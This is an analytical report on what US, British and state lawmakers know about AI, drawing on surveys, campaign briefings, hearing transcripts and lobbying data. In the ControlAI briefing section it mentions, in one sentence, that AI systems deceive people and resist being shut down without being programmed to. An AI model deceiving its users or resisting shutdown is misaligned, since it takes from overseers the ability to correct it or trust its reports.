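State legislators are a closer comparison to Congress, since they pass laws on AI themselves. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021. Only 129 offices, in 44 states, took part, or just under 2%. Republicans made up 65% of those who replied, compared with 54% of all state legislators. With around 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a ten-point gap between the parties' answers could easily be due to chance. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it is best read as showing what legislators thought before most of them had used a chatbot.

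The parties differed little on the general questions. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it better to start regulating right away than to wait. The parties disagreed more about how to do it. Democrats were more likely to choose formal government regulation (67%, against 38% of Republicans), while most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Support for building up the government's own expertise in AI was also about 31 points lower among Republicans, a gap too large to attribute to the small sample.

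Jacobson and colleagues then looked at how states had passed AI laws and saw much the same pattern. In 2019, Idaho legislators took up a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. An early version required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a concern, and the bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept the part that opened the software to public inspection, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later, Colorado legislators debated AI in insurance pricing as a question of racial discrimination throughout, and voted along party lines.

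The local officials, too, differed by party much more in the policies they favored than in the effects they expected. A legislator's stated worry about AI is therefore a poor guide to which bill they would vote for.

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* reports on a March 2026 poll in which 40 members of the state's General Assembly anonymously answered six questions. Most of them used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% wanted the states to, compared with 28% and 40% among Republicans. These percentages are consistent with a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73% would be eleven people. Overall, 38% of respondents were undecided about whether government should use AI more.

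Only 10% of the Ohio legislators, or four people, said they mainly saw AI as a matter of job displacement. This figure isn't comparable to the 48% of local officials who expected fewer jobs, and it doesn't show that lawmakers had stopped worrying, because the Ohio question was about each member's *primary* view. A member who thought AI would save them an hour a day and also put thousands of Ohioans out of work had to pick one, and had so far experienced only the time savings.

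### How well lawmakers say they understand it

In Britain, the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 MPs about AI between May 3 and May 31, 2023, for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. If the 108 were a random sample of the 650 members of the House of Commons, the margin of error on the second figure is about seven points either way, so probably fewer than a third of all MPs felt they understood.

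The British government of the day planned to leave AI to existing regulators. Verdict, a technology news site, reported from the same survey that 69% of MPs lacked confidence in these regulators, and UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reported that 6% thought they had the necessary skills. The senators who told Altman that Congress could not keep up wanted an expert agency to regulate AI, whereas most British MPs doubted that their country's agencies had enough expertise.

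American local officials gave similar answers about themselves. Just over half told Hatz and colleagues that they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would.

All of these are self-ratings, and nobody tested the respondents' knowledge. Self-ratings can overstate or understate how well people understand AI. Understatement may be common here, because leading AI researchers disagree about "what AI will mean for society". An MP who had read a great deal about that question might well have been among those who said no.

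Another possible measure of lawmakers' knowledge is how much they use AI. Critics in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) argue that politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing if they never use it. They have a point, since someone who last used a chatbot in 2023 is picturing a much weaker technology than the one they are voting on. But senators are allowed to use only the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). Use is also a poor measure of understanding. A legislator who tidies up a speech with a chatbot learns that AI can write, but learns nothing about what it might do to a hospital's computers.

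Some training is available. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave congressional staff three days of sessions that August. Legislatures outside Washington also report a shortage of AI knowledge. Senedd's *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future*, the Welsh Parliament's account of an international conference, lists members who do not understand AI well enough to legislate on it among the main obstacles, ahead of money. The IPU, the global organization of national parliaments, reports that Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all of its members and staff before designing a training course, and found uneven knowledge and large gaps. A similar survey of every member of Congress would settle many of the questions below.

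### Scoring what members of Congress have said

Without such a survey, one independent analyst used language models to estimate members' views from their public statements, at a cost of about $300. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, searched the web for each sitting member's remarks on AI and compiled notes with quotations. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then used the results to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. On the China scale, 0 meant the member never mentioned China, 50 meant it was one consideration among several, and 100 meant it was the only one. Finally, the analyst plotted the scores against a measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

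Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members, split almost evenly between the parties, took AGI seriously, but in quite different ways. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, compared humanity's position to that of the Neanderthals when our ancestors arrived. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, described AGI as a possible finish line in the race with China. The members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats, but there were so few of them that a handful of speeches could change that pattern.

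The method can go wrong at each step, and we can check it against the 2023 record. The list of roughly 20 people omits Hirono, who discussed AGI with Altman and Marcus, and Schumer, who held the doomsday forum, though both plainly belong on it. Claude's search may have missed their remarks, or GPT-4o may have given more weight to later ones.

The list also includes some who may not belong. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri is quoted as saying that AI will probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which a person could believe without expecting AGI. Representative Dan Crenshaw of Texas is included largely because of a podcast from 2023. Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, who asked at a House hearing in June 2025 about AI escaping the control of every government, is included on the basis of very few statements. A language model asked for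 a score will produce one even when it has very little text to go on. The analyst checked many of the quotations and found nearly all of them accurate, but described the scores themselves as noisy. The figure of 20 also depends on the cutoff chosen and on how the instructions to GPT-4o defined the top of each scale.

The search supports only the rough conclusion that, at the time, a small minority of members had publicly treated AGI as a real prospect. Even if the search missed half of them, the total would be 40, which is less than a tenth of Congress.

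Three of the members who scored highest on concern have some technical training. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist and chip designer who first programmed neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, at a particle physics laboratory in the 1990s. He has become much more worried over the past five years because he sees a similarity between how AI develops and how living things evolve, and evolution has produced many creatures that survive by deception. Representative Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree from Stanford and has said AI could "destroy the world, literally". Representative Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. He argues that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction would be too much to ignore, though he doesn't claim that extinction is likely.

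Three people are too few to show that those who understand AI fear it, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who has a master's degree in AI but isn't on the list, is a counterexample. Beyer may also have gone back to school because he was already concerned, rather than becoming concerned through his studies.

### Fifty to seventy meetings in Washington

People who brief lawmakers in private hear things that don't appear in public transcripts. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, is a conversation about Akash Wasil's trip to Washington in May and June 2023. Wasil was then working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. He sent a mass email to congressional staff who handled technology policy and had 50 to 70 meetings, mostly with junior and mid-level aides. He met only two members of Congress.

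Hardly anyone laughed at the idea of extinction, though Wasil had expected them to. Most of the aides had no firm opinion, were glad to have someone to ask, and began with basic questions, such as what a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) is and how many companies build frontier AI. Their job was to advise a member on technology, and they were interested enough to answer an email about AI, so the offices that didn't reply probably knew less.

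Many of the aides seemed sincerely worried about extinction but had no intention of doing anything about it. As Wasil describes it, they were glad somebody else was thinking about the problem. Around 10% of offices said their member was very interested and might introduce or help lead legislation. By the end, he could name about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a great deal and were in a position to help advance a bill.

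He acknowledges weaknesses in his evidence. Aides are supposed to be nice to visitors, so they would not have told him he had wasted their time. He also played down superintelligence and loss of control by mentioning them in a longer list of dangers, so aides who nodded may have been agreeing with something else on the list.

The gaps remained two years later. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, quotes an American advocate at length. In February 2025, the advocate met a representative who did not know that people can't tell how a language model works just by looking inside it. That April, the director of a member's district office asked the advocate for something to help explain what a data center is. The advocate picked these anecdotes because they were striking, so they don't show how common such gaps were.

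### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

García Martínez works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 first briefings to British parliamentarians or their staff, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. At the end she asked them to sign a statement.

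*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), written after roughly the first 70 meetings, describes what lawmakers knew about AI before they were briefed. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used a chatbot now and then for simple jobs such as help with a speech. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. A parliamentarian was confident that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Some assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against anyone. Many were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to.

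Few of these lawmakers had spoken about the risks of AI, mainly because they had no time to learn about them. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their day on constituents' problems, and some Lords have none. Several offices said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that hearing about the risks was a change. Lawmakers also feared looking foolish. When ControlAI first showed its statement around, aides and MPs said that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Some lawmakers did not know what a single legislator should do. "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do," one told García Martínez.

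One in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 signed, and the total number of signatories passed 100 by February 2026. In a later count, lgonza and a co-writer report 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, 93 of whom sat in Westminster. They say that about 48.5% of lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They declare the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft.

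The two rates may not count quite the same thing, but if the rate did rise, García Martínez's account suggests why. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Once 40 or 50 people had signed, the rest came more easily because supporters introduced their colleagues and MPs could see names they trusted on the list.

### What a signature is worth, and what silence is worth

This helps the campaign, but it makes the signatures a less reliable measure of understanding. If a briefing persuades more people when their friends have already signed, the friends' support is part of what persuades them. lgonza also estimates that five to ten parliamentarians signed because of emails from the public, without a briefing.

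The statement's wording also matters, because an MP could sign it without having a view on how likely extinction is or when superintelligence might arrive. It correctly reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A governing-party MP could sign just because the government ought to keep that promise. The statement does not mention the prohibition that ControlAI actually wants. When one US group raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff, it found that the meeting tended to end soon afterward.

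A briefing presents one side of a disputed question to someone who is usually polite, and the same MP may respond just as warmly to a technology company's lobbyist the next morning. A lawmaker can also repeat a statement without understanding it, as Blumenthal did in May 2023 when he read out a sentence about extinction and took it to be about jobs. García Martínez herself sets a better standard, that supporters should be able to explain the issue to constituents and colleagues in their own words. Counting how many could still do that a month after the meeting would be more useful than counting signatures.

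Actions that take work are better evidence of what lawmakers understand. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, so even this is an imperfect test of the MPs' understanding, but they had to defend a specific power in public. The number of people in Westminster who had thought the matter through is probably closer to 11 than to 93, although some who understood it well will have disliked the amendment.

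A lawmaker's silence is also hard to interpret. Some of the 151 members of Congress without a substantial statement may know a good deal about AI. Wasil met aides who were worried but had no plans to act, and most of the British signatories had kept quiet until someone asked them.

A lawmaker's silence about AI is weak evidence that they know little about it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 95% of members who know little about AI never speak about it, and that 85% of those who know a lot never do either. If a senator is equally likely to be in either group, learning that they have never spoken about AI raises the chance that they know little from 50% to about 53%. Silence would be strong evidence of ignorance only if well-informed members nearly always spoke up, and the briefings suggest that they don't.

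### What the measurements support together

The surveys and the campaigners' accounts are both weak evidence, but their biases run in opposite directions. People who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably more interested in it than people who ignore it, so the surveys likely overstate what lawmakers know. Campaigners have a reason to understate it, because their briefings look more useful when lawmakers know less. Both sources still indicate that between 2022 and early 2025 most lawmakers and their aides knew only a little about AI, and many of them admitted it.

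What lawmakers know in late 2026 is much less certain. Forty Ohioans and some press reports are thin evidence, and lawmakers must have learned something from three years of hearings, boot camps and chatbots. But the technology has also advanced, so they could know more than they did in 2023 and still be further behind it.

This evidence doesn't show whether lawmakers expect too much or too little of AI. The surveys recorded whether officials expected something to increase or decrease, but almost never by how much or by when. On extinction and loss of control, the only evidence is public remarks by a few dozen members and signatures on a carefully worded statement, which don't show even the direction of lawmakers' expectations.

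The measurements count against the popular explanation that Congress leaves some AI questions alone because members don't understand them. By the summer of 2023, three-quarters of local officials wanted the government to regulate AI, though about half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Idaho's legislators voted unanimously for a law on software that few of them can have understood in any detail. Lawmakers who know little about AI have still acted on it when they had some other reason to.

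## How home-state interests shape lawmakers' questions

Re-election is the most obvious of these other reasons. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew worked out how members would behave if they cared only about winning the next election. He called such members "single-minded seekers of reelection". Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen use the phrase to introduce his argument in *Congress* (2012).

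Mayhew expected these members to put their effort into three activities. Wikisum's *Mayhew*, a set of graduate students' study notes, describes them. Advertising means getting seen, for example at a ribbon cutting or in an interview. Credit claiming means taking credit for a particular benefit, such as a grant to a local college. Position taking means using a speech or a vote mainly to express a popular position rather than to change policy. By asking a question at a televised hearing, a senator can advertise and take a position with little effort and without committing to anything.

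Mayhew didn't claim that reelection is members' only motive. A lecture by Magazinnik in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT course, adds career advancement, good policy and winning a majority for one's party. The bigger difficulty is that almost any question can be explained as position taking after the fact. Whether a senator asks about songwriters or extinction, she can be said to be courting people who care about that subject. To be testable, the theory has to predict which lawmakers will ask about which subjects, using facts about each state recorded beforehand.

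### The constituents a member can see

A member who wants to please voters also has to know what they want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, checked how well state politicians know this. In October 2014 they surveyed candidates for state legislatures, including sitting legislators who were running again. About 1,800 replied, a response rate of 20.8%. Each candidate estimated what percentage of their district would agree with each of five policy statements. The researchers compared these estimates with the answers of 56,200 members of the public to nearly identical questions.

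The guesses were often far off. In the average district, 84% of people supported background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians put the figure at 48%. For a ban on assault rifles, support was 57% and the average guess was 39%. The error was smaller for same-sex marriage (57% support, with an average guess of 50%), but the politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were on all seven issues. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats erred in the same direction, as did politicians in very competitive districts.

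Politicians could tell a liberal district from a conservative one, since their guesses rose and fell with actual opinion. But they overestimated how conservative their districts were by a roughly constant amount. Broockman and Skovron suspect this is because of who contacts politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. The researchers say the bias could shrink or even reverse if different people started calling.

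The aides who advise members of Congress also misjudge what constituents want. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) emailed the chief of staff and the legislative director, or their nearest equivalents, in every House and Senate office in August 2016. They got answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. More than 80% of these aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice. Yet 91% underestimated their own constituents' support for background checks, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

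Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had 75 aides predict their boss's winning margin that November. Aides who expected a close race were not consistently better at guessing what voters thought, which suggests that fear of losing does not give an office a better sense of its voters' views. This is a fairly weak test, because no aide predicted a loss and half predicted a win of 23 points or more.

Aides' own opinions and their contact with business and conservative groups were better predictors of their errors. The researchers also ran a list experiment, a way of asking about something embarrassing. Everyone reports only how many statements on a list are true of them, and half the people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to. In this experiment, the difference implied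 that about 45% of aides had changed their minds about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. In another experiment, aides were more likely to see a letter as representative of their constituents when it came from a business than when it came from ordinary people.

Follow-up interviews with 18 of the aides help explain how a subject gets a member's attention. Offices generally log every call, email and letter in a database that sorts them by subject. At weekly meetings with the member, staff review the subjects constituents raised most often, which helps decide what the office works on.

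Neither survey asked about AI. But voters had argued about guns and health care for decades, and Congress had voted on both within the previous year. If aides misjudged opinion on those issues, they probably knew even less about what their constituents thought of AI in 2023. The weekly tally also favors people who already know AI affects them and have an organization to write on their behalf, such as songwriters with a trade association.

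Later research, mostly on unelected officials and other elites, points to another source of error. A researcher interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, described a large and persistent "false consensus effect", in which elites believe that the public agrees with them. The researcher's team found less support for a general conservative bias. The false consensus effect is a reason to be careful when a senator reports what people back home are saying. Blumenthal reported in July 2023 that people in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary", but he had already used the word himself in May and credited it to Altman. Many constituents may well have said it to him, but he was probably also listening for it.

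### What thirteen senators asked about

The May 2023 hearing provides a small dataset for testing how much home states matter. The table below uses the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, and its last column is an inference except where a senator stated the reason.

| Senator | State | Main subjects | Likely source of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blumenthal | Connecticut | Jobs, testing and labels, enforcement | 20 years as state attorney general; chaired the hearing |
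| Hawley | Missouri | Manipulation of voters, the right to sue | Earlier hearings on Google and social media |
| Durbin | Illinois | Liability, whether government can keep up | Child-safety bills his committee had passed the week before |
| Blackburn | Tennessee | Songwriters' rights, privacy | Home-state music industry; work on a privacy law |
| Klobuchar | Minnesota | False election information, local newspapers | Chair of the Rules Committee; her own bills |
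| Graham | South Carolina | Lawsuits, licensing | Opposition to the legal shield for social media |
| Coons | Delaware | Values built into AI, international rules | Concern about China and democracy; a social media bill |
| Kennedy | Louisiana | Reforms in plain English | None evident |
| Hirono | Hawaii | Harmful content, licensing | A fake photograph in the news; her staff's experiments with AI |
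| Padilla | California | Languages other than English, bias | Probably his state's many speakers of other languages |
| Ossoff | Georgia | What a law should cover, police searches, children | None evident |
| Booker | New Jersey | The power of a few large companies | Experience with earlier internet companies |
| Welch | Vermont | A new agency and its dangers | His own bill to create one |

Only Blackburn's questions clearly reflect a home-state interest. She told the witnesses that she had recently visited the Nashville Technology Council, where people from health care, finance and logistics had talked about AI. She then turned to Tennessee's songwriters and artists. She had asked ChatGPT that weekend for a song that sounded like the country singer Garth Brooks, and she asked who would own such a song and how the artist would be paid. She also asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not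 train its models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. He said that creators deserved control over their work, but he did not make the promise.

Padilla's questions are weaker evidence of home-state influence. He pointed out that many Americans prefer a language other than English and that most research on fairness in AI had looked at English. This matters in California, but he didn't mention the state, and the concern could just as easily have come from his wider interest in bias. He also said he was excited about "positive AI innovation," but he asked about languages and bias, not about how regulation would affect AI companies. OpenAI was based in California, so he might have asked about those effects if a local industry's interests reliably drove a senator's questions.

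Klobuchar's interest in local newspapers is harder to tie to her home state, because every state has newspapers in trouble. She cited a national forecast that a third of those in business two decades earlier would be gone by 2025. She also had a bill to let news organizations bargain with Google and Facebook over payment. When Marcus agreed that AI would make things worse for local news, she thanked him for making the argument "why we have to mark up this bill again in June". So her question was at least partly meant to help a bill she had already written.

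Lawmakers' own bills explain more of the questions in the table than their home states do. Welch, who was about to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission, asked what could go wrong with one. Coons brought up a bill to open social media companies' data to researchers, and Durbin his committee's child-safety bills. But this explanation has exceptions too, since Kennedy had sponsored the newspaper bill with Klobuchar but didn't ask about newspapers.

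None of the thirteen senators asked how many jobs AI might eliminate in their own state. Blumenthal called job loss his biggest nightmare but did not mention any Connecticut employer. Senators may be responding to the people they hear from. In May 2023, songwriters already had a complaint about AI, but most office workers did not. A focus on re-election would explain the senators' questions less well, since songwriters are only a small share of voters with jobs.

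### How unusual is Nashville?

"Tennessee has a lot of musicians" is true, but a test of the theory needs a number. Economists use the location quotient (LQ), which compares an occupation's share of local jobs with its share of jobs in the whole country:

LQ = (local share of jobs in an occupation) / (national share)

A location quotient (LQ) of 1 means an occupation is as common locally as nationally. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Nashville area had 1,450 musicians and singers in May 2023, the month of the hearing, or 1.35 per 1,000 jobs. The country had 35,520 among roughly 152 million jobs, or about 0.234 per 1,000. Dividing the local rate by the national rate gives Nashville's LQ, which the Bureau publishes as 5.75 based on unrounded figures. At the national rate, the area would have had about 250 musicians and singers.

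Tennessee as a whole had an LQ of 2.48, and Nashville accounts for all of the excess. Only 420 of the state's 1,870 musicians and singers worked outside the Nashville area, among roughly 2.1 million jobs there. That is an LQ of about 0.8, slightly below the national average. Even in Nashville, only about one job in 740 belonged to a musician or singer, so a high LQ doesn't mean a large number of votes. If musicians influence Tennessee's senators, it must be through something else, such as organization, fame, the businesses around them or the state's pride in its music. Blackburn called Tennessee's "the best creative community on the face of the earth".

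These figures also leave out many of the people she was talking about, including the self-employed, who make up most of the profession. Wagedex's *Musicians and Singers Pay* (2026), which republishes federal data, lists 36,180 wage jobs for 2025 but 170,400 jobs including the self-employed. The occupation also covers only people who play or sing, so songwriters who never perform are not counted.

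Hawaii doesn't fit the theory that a state's concentration of musicians predicts its senators' questions about musicians' livelihoods. Its LQ for musicians and singers was 5.47, the highest of any state and more than twice that of Tennessee, which came second, so the theory would predict such questions from both Blackburn and Hirono. Next came Nevada, New York and Oregon, which had no senator at the hearing. Hirono's staff had used AI to make her favorite band, the Korean group BTS, appear to sing another artist's song, and she found the result convincing. But she used the example to show how much AI could do, and didn't ask whether anyone should pay the musicians.

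Many of Hawaii's musicians probably play live for tourists, and computer-generated songs are little threat to that work. Nashville's music business sells recordings and songs, which AI can imitate. This could explain the difference, and if it does, a good measure would count people whose income depends on copyright. But it is easy to invent a better measure after the first one has failed, and two states are too few to test the new one.

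### Do committee posts explain the questions better?

Members' roles in Congress may also shape their questions, regardless of what their states produce. Klobuchar said she would focus on election misinformation because it was part of her job as chair of the Rules Committee, which deals with federal elections. Her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street.

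Klobuchar's chairmanship of the Rules Committee clearly mattered, but Hawley, Coons and Hirono also asked about elections without citing any such post. Hawley opened his questions with the subject. A presidential election was eighteen months away, and every senator there had an interest in how campaigns work. Klobuchar would probably have asked about elections even without the chairmanship, but she might not have asked about polling places.

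Coons is a better test of whether committee posts determine lawmakers' questions. He chaired the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property, so if they did, he should have been the one to ask about songwriters. Instead, he asked how a model gets its values, how to promote AI that strengthens democracy, and which international body should bring countries together. He mentioned his chairmanship only at the end, to announce hearings in June and July on AI, patents and copyright. Similarly, Blumenthal said he had received many classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee, but that national security would have to wait for another day.

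In these two cases, a committee post gave the senator either power over a future hearing or knowledge that he chose not to use that day. A chair can schedule a hearing on copyright, which an ordinary member can't do by asking questions. Committee posts therefore matter more for which AI subjects get hearings than for what senators ask at them.

The table also can't show the largest effect that committees could have, because all thirteen senators sat on the same one. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, lawsuits and the legal shield for social media companies, which helps explain why the senators talked so much about these subjects. Thirteen members of the Agriculture Committee would have asked Altman about different things.

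### Call centers and data centers

A local interest is more likely to lead to a bill when it gives members something specific to prevent. In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. It would require employers to give notice before moving call-center work overseas, and would make those that do so ineligible for some federal grants and loans. Companies would also have to tell callers when they are talking to AI and let them ask for a person in the United States.

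Call-center workers are much easier for a senator to notice than the scattered claims processors in the earlier wheat-state example. A call center may employ hundreds of people in one building, and the local news covers it when it closes. Members of Congress had also been introducing bills against moving call centers abroad for more than a decade before Gallego and Justice introduced theirs, so the two could add AI to a cause that already had supporters in both parties. Their bill is good evidence that they wanted to protect these jobs, but it doesn't show how many they expected AI to take.

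Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, create a different kind of local interest. People who live near a proposed data center can object to its noise, its use of water and land, or its effect on their electricity bills, whatever they think of AI. Others in the district may want the construction work and tax revenue, so a lawmaker can claim credit for bringing a data center in or for keeping one out. By 2026, local opposition and worries about power bills had led to calls for a moratorium on new data centers.

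Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made a prominent call for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, but home-state interests don't explain it very well because Vermont is not a major location for them. His career-long criticism of large companies and his national following explain his position better. His reasons also went beyond electricity and included AI's effect on workers. For other members, a speech about data centers may be entirely about power bills. Anyone measuring attention to AI should count data centers separately, because a member can spend a year on them without considering what AI will be able to do.

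Widespread national worry about AI may not be enough to make a member act. A member who wants to be re-elected also needs to know whether any of the worried voters would change their vote because of it. For example, 87% of Americans supported gun background checks in 2014, according to Broockman and Skovron's data, but Congress voted on them in June 2016 and passed nothing. If voters are worried about AI but rank it well below prices or health care, their representative can agree with them in a speech and do nothing more. A smaller group that turns up at every meeting about a data center is harder to ignore. A poll on AI is therefore most useful when it also asks people to rank AI against other problems and reports the answers by state or district.

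### What a proper test would need

Thirteen senators at one hearing are too few to separate the effects of home state, party and committee. A proper test would cover every member over several years and fit an equation like this one:

attention = a + b₁ × exposure + b₂ × local industry + b₃ × party + b₄ × committee + error

Attention would be a member's issue attention to one AI subject, such as jobs or copyright. Exposure would be the average *occupational exposure* of jobs in the member's district, meaning the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Location quotients would measure local industry. The regression would estimate how much attention changes with each of the other variables when the rest stay the same. If home-state interests matter, b₁ or b₂ should be clearly above zero.

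The main problem with holding committee constant is that members have a say in which committees they join. A Tennessee senator who cares about songwriters has good reason to want a seat on Judiciary, because it handles copyright. As a made-up example, suppose that members of Judiciary spend 10% of their questions on copyright and all other members spend none, and that 80% of members from music states sit on Judiciary, compared with 20% of the rest. Members from music states will then average 8% and everyone else 2%. But that gap disappears once the regression holds committee constant, because members of the same committee ask about copyright equally often wherever they come from.

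Music may still matter despite this result. If members joined Judiciary because of their states' music industries, then home-state interest caused the whole gap, and the committee was only how they acted on it. If they got their seats through seniority or luck, the committee caused the gap. The regression gives the same result in both cases. Leaving committee out of the regression doesn't help, because it would then attribute the whole gap to the home state even if members got their seats by luck.

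Researchers can separate the influence of local interests from that of party and committee by looking for cases in which only one of these changes. When a state redraws its House districts, some members gain a new set of employers while keeping their party and often their committees. If a member whose new district includes a large call center starts asking about AI and customer service, and colleagues with unchanged districts do not, local interest is the likely cause. Researchers can study the effect of committees when a member loses a committee seat because the other party won a majority, since the member's district stays the same. They can also compare two senators from the same state, who usually sit on different committees. The May 2023 hearing had no such pair, as its thirteen senators came from thirteen different states.

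Even a well-designed test could mistake lobbying for local interest. The Nashville Technology Council is both a group of constituents and an organized business group, and Blackburn's account of her visit doesn't show which role got her attention. The aides whom Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed had trouble making the same distinction in letters from businesses. To separate the two, a researcher would need to record who met with and donated to each member, as well as who lives in the district.

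## How companies and advocacy groups shape the agenda

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter and political committees to report their donors and advertising. The Senate publishes transcripts of its hearings. But nobody has to disclose who informally explained AI to an aide or who wrote the first draft of a clause, so spending is much easier to trace than its effects.

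Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Agenda-setting, which means steering officials toward some problems and remedies and away from others, came up in 15 interviews as a way for companies to influence American policy. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. These are expert opinions from before the AI industry began spending heavily on elections, and they don't measure how well any of the methods worked.

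### Who testifies

Testimony is the easiest channel to study. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with the May and July hearings described earlier. Twenty-one people testified for a total of 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony by the idea of AI they conveyed. She was looking for ideas that company representatives put forward and senators took up.

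She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own table lists 21 people. By that table, eight belonged purely to the technology industry and another five had some present or past tie to it. But those five include Marcus and Bengio, who had come to warn the senators, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who appeared at a hearing for insiders. The other eight were academics, news media representatives and one state official. None of the 21 came from a labor union, although Blumenthal had called job loss his biggest nightmare.

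Leach found three ideas that companies and senators shared:

- **AI will bring tremendous benefits.** Altman told the May 2023 hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat.
- **Nobody can stop AI.** William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Booker used the same image.
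- **American AI companies serve American values.** Leach calls this "AI nationalism". Coons, for example, worried that China was building the Communist Party's values into its AI.

The order of events supports Leach's account of the cancer example, since Altman spoke two months before Blumenthal. It doesn't support Leach's account of the other two examples. Booker talked about the genie in May 2023, before Dally testified at the third hearing. Coons also spoke in May, before either of the executives Leach quotes on foreign competition. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies in private, perhaps at their dinner with Altman. Or they may already have held them, in which case the executives were telling them what they wanted to hear.

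Leach coded the testimony alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have found the same ideas. She also gives representative quotations rather than counts. She starts from the view that AI models only copy and predict, and don't learn or know anything, which AI's recent results in mathematics and science have made hard to defend. A reader who doesn't share that view would count some of the promises as forecasts rather than misunderstandings. Her list of witnesses is better evidence than her list of ideas, because it shows whom the subcommittee chose to hear and doesn't depend on any view of AI.

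### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying reports, counted roughly 460 organizations that lobbied on AI in 2023 and roughly 650 in 2024. According to Financial Times reporting relayed in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million over the same period, much as in earlier years.

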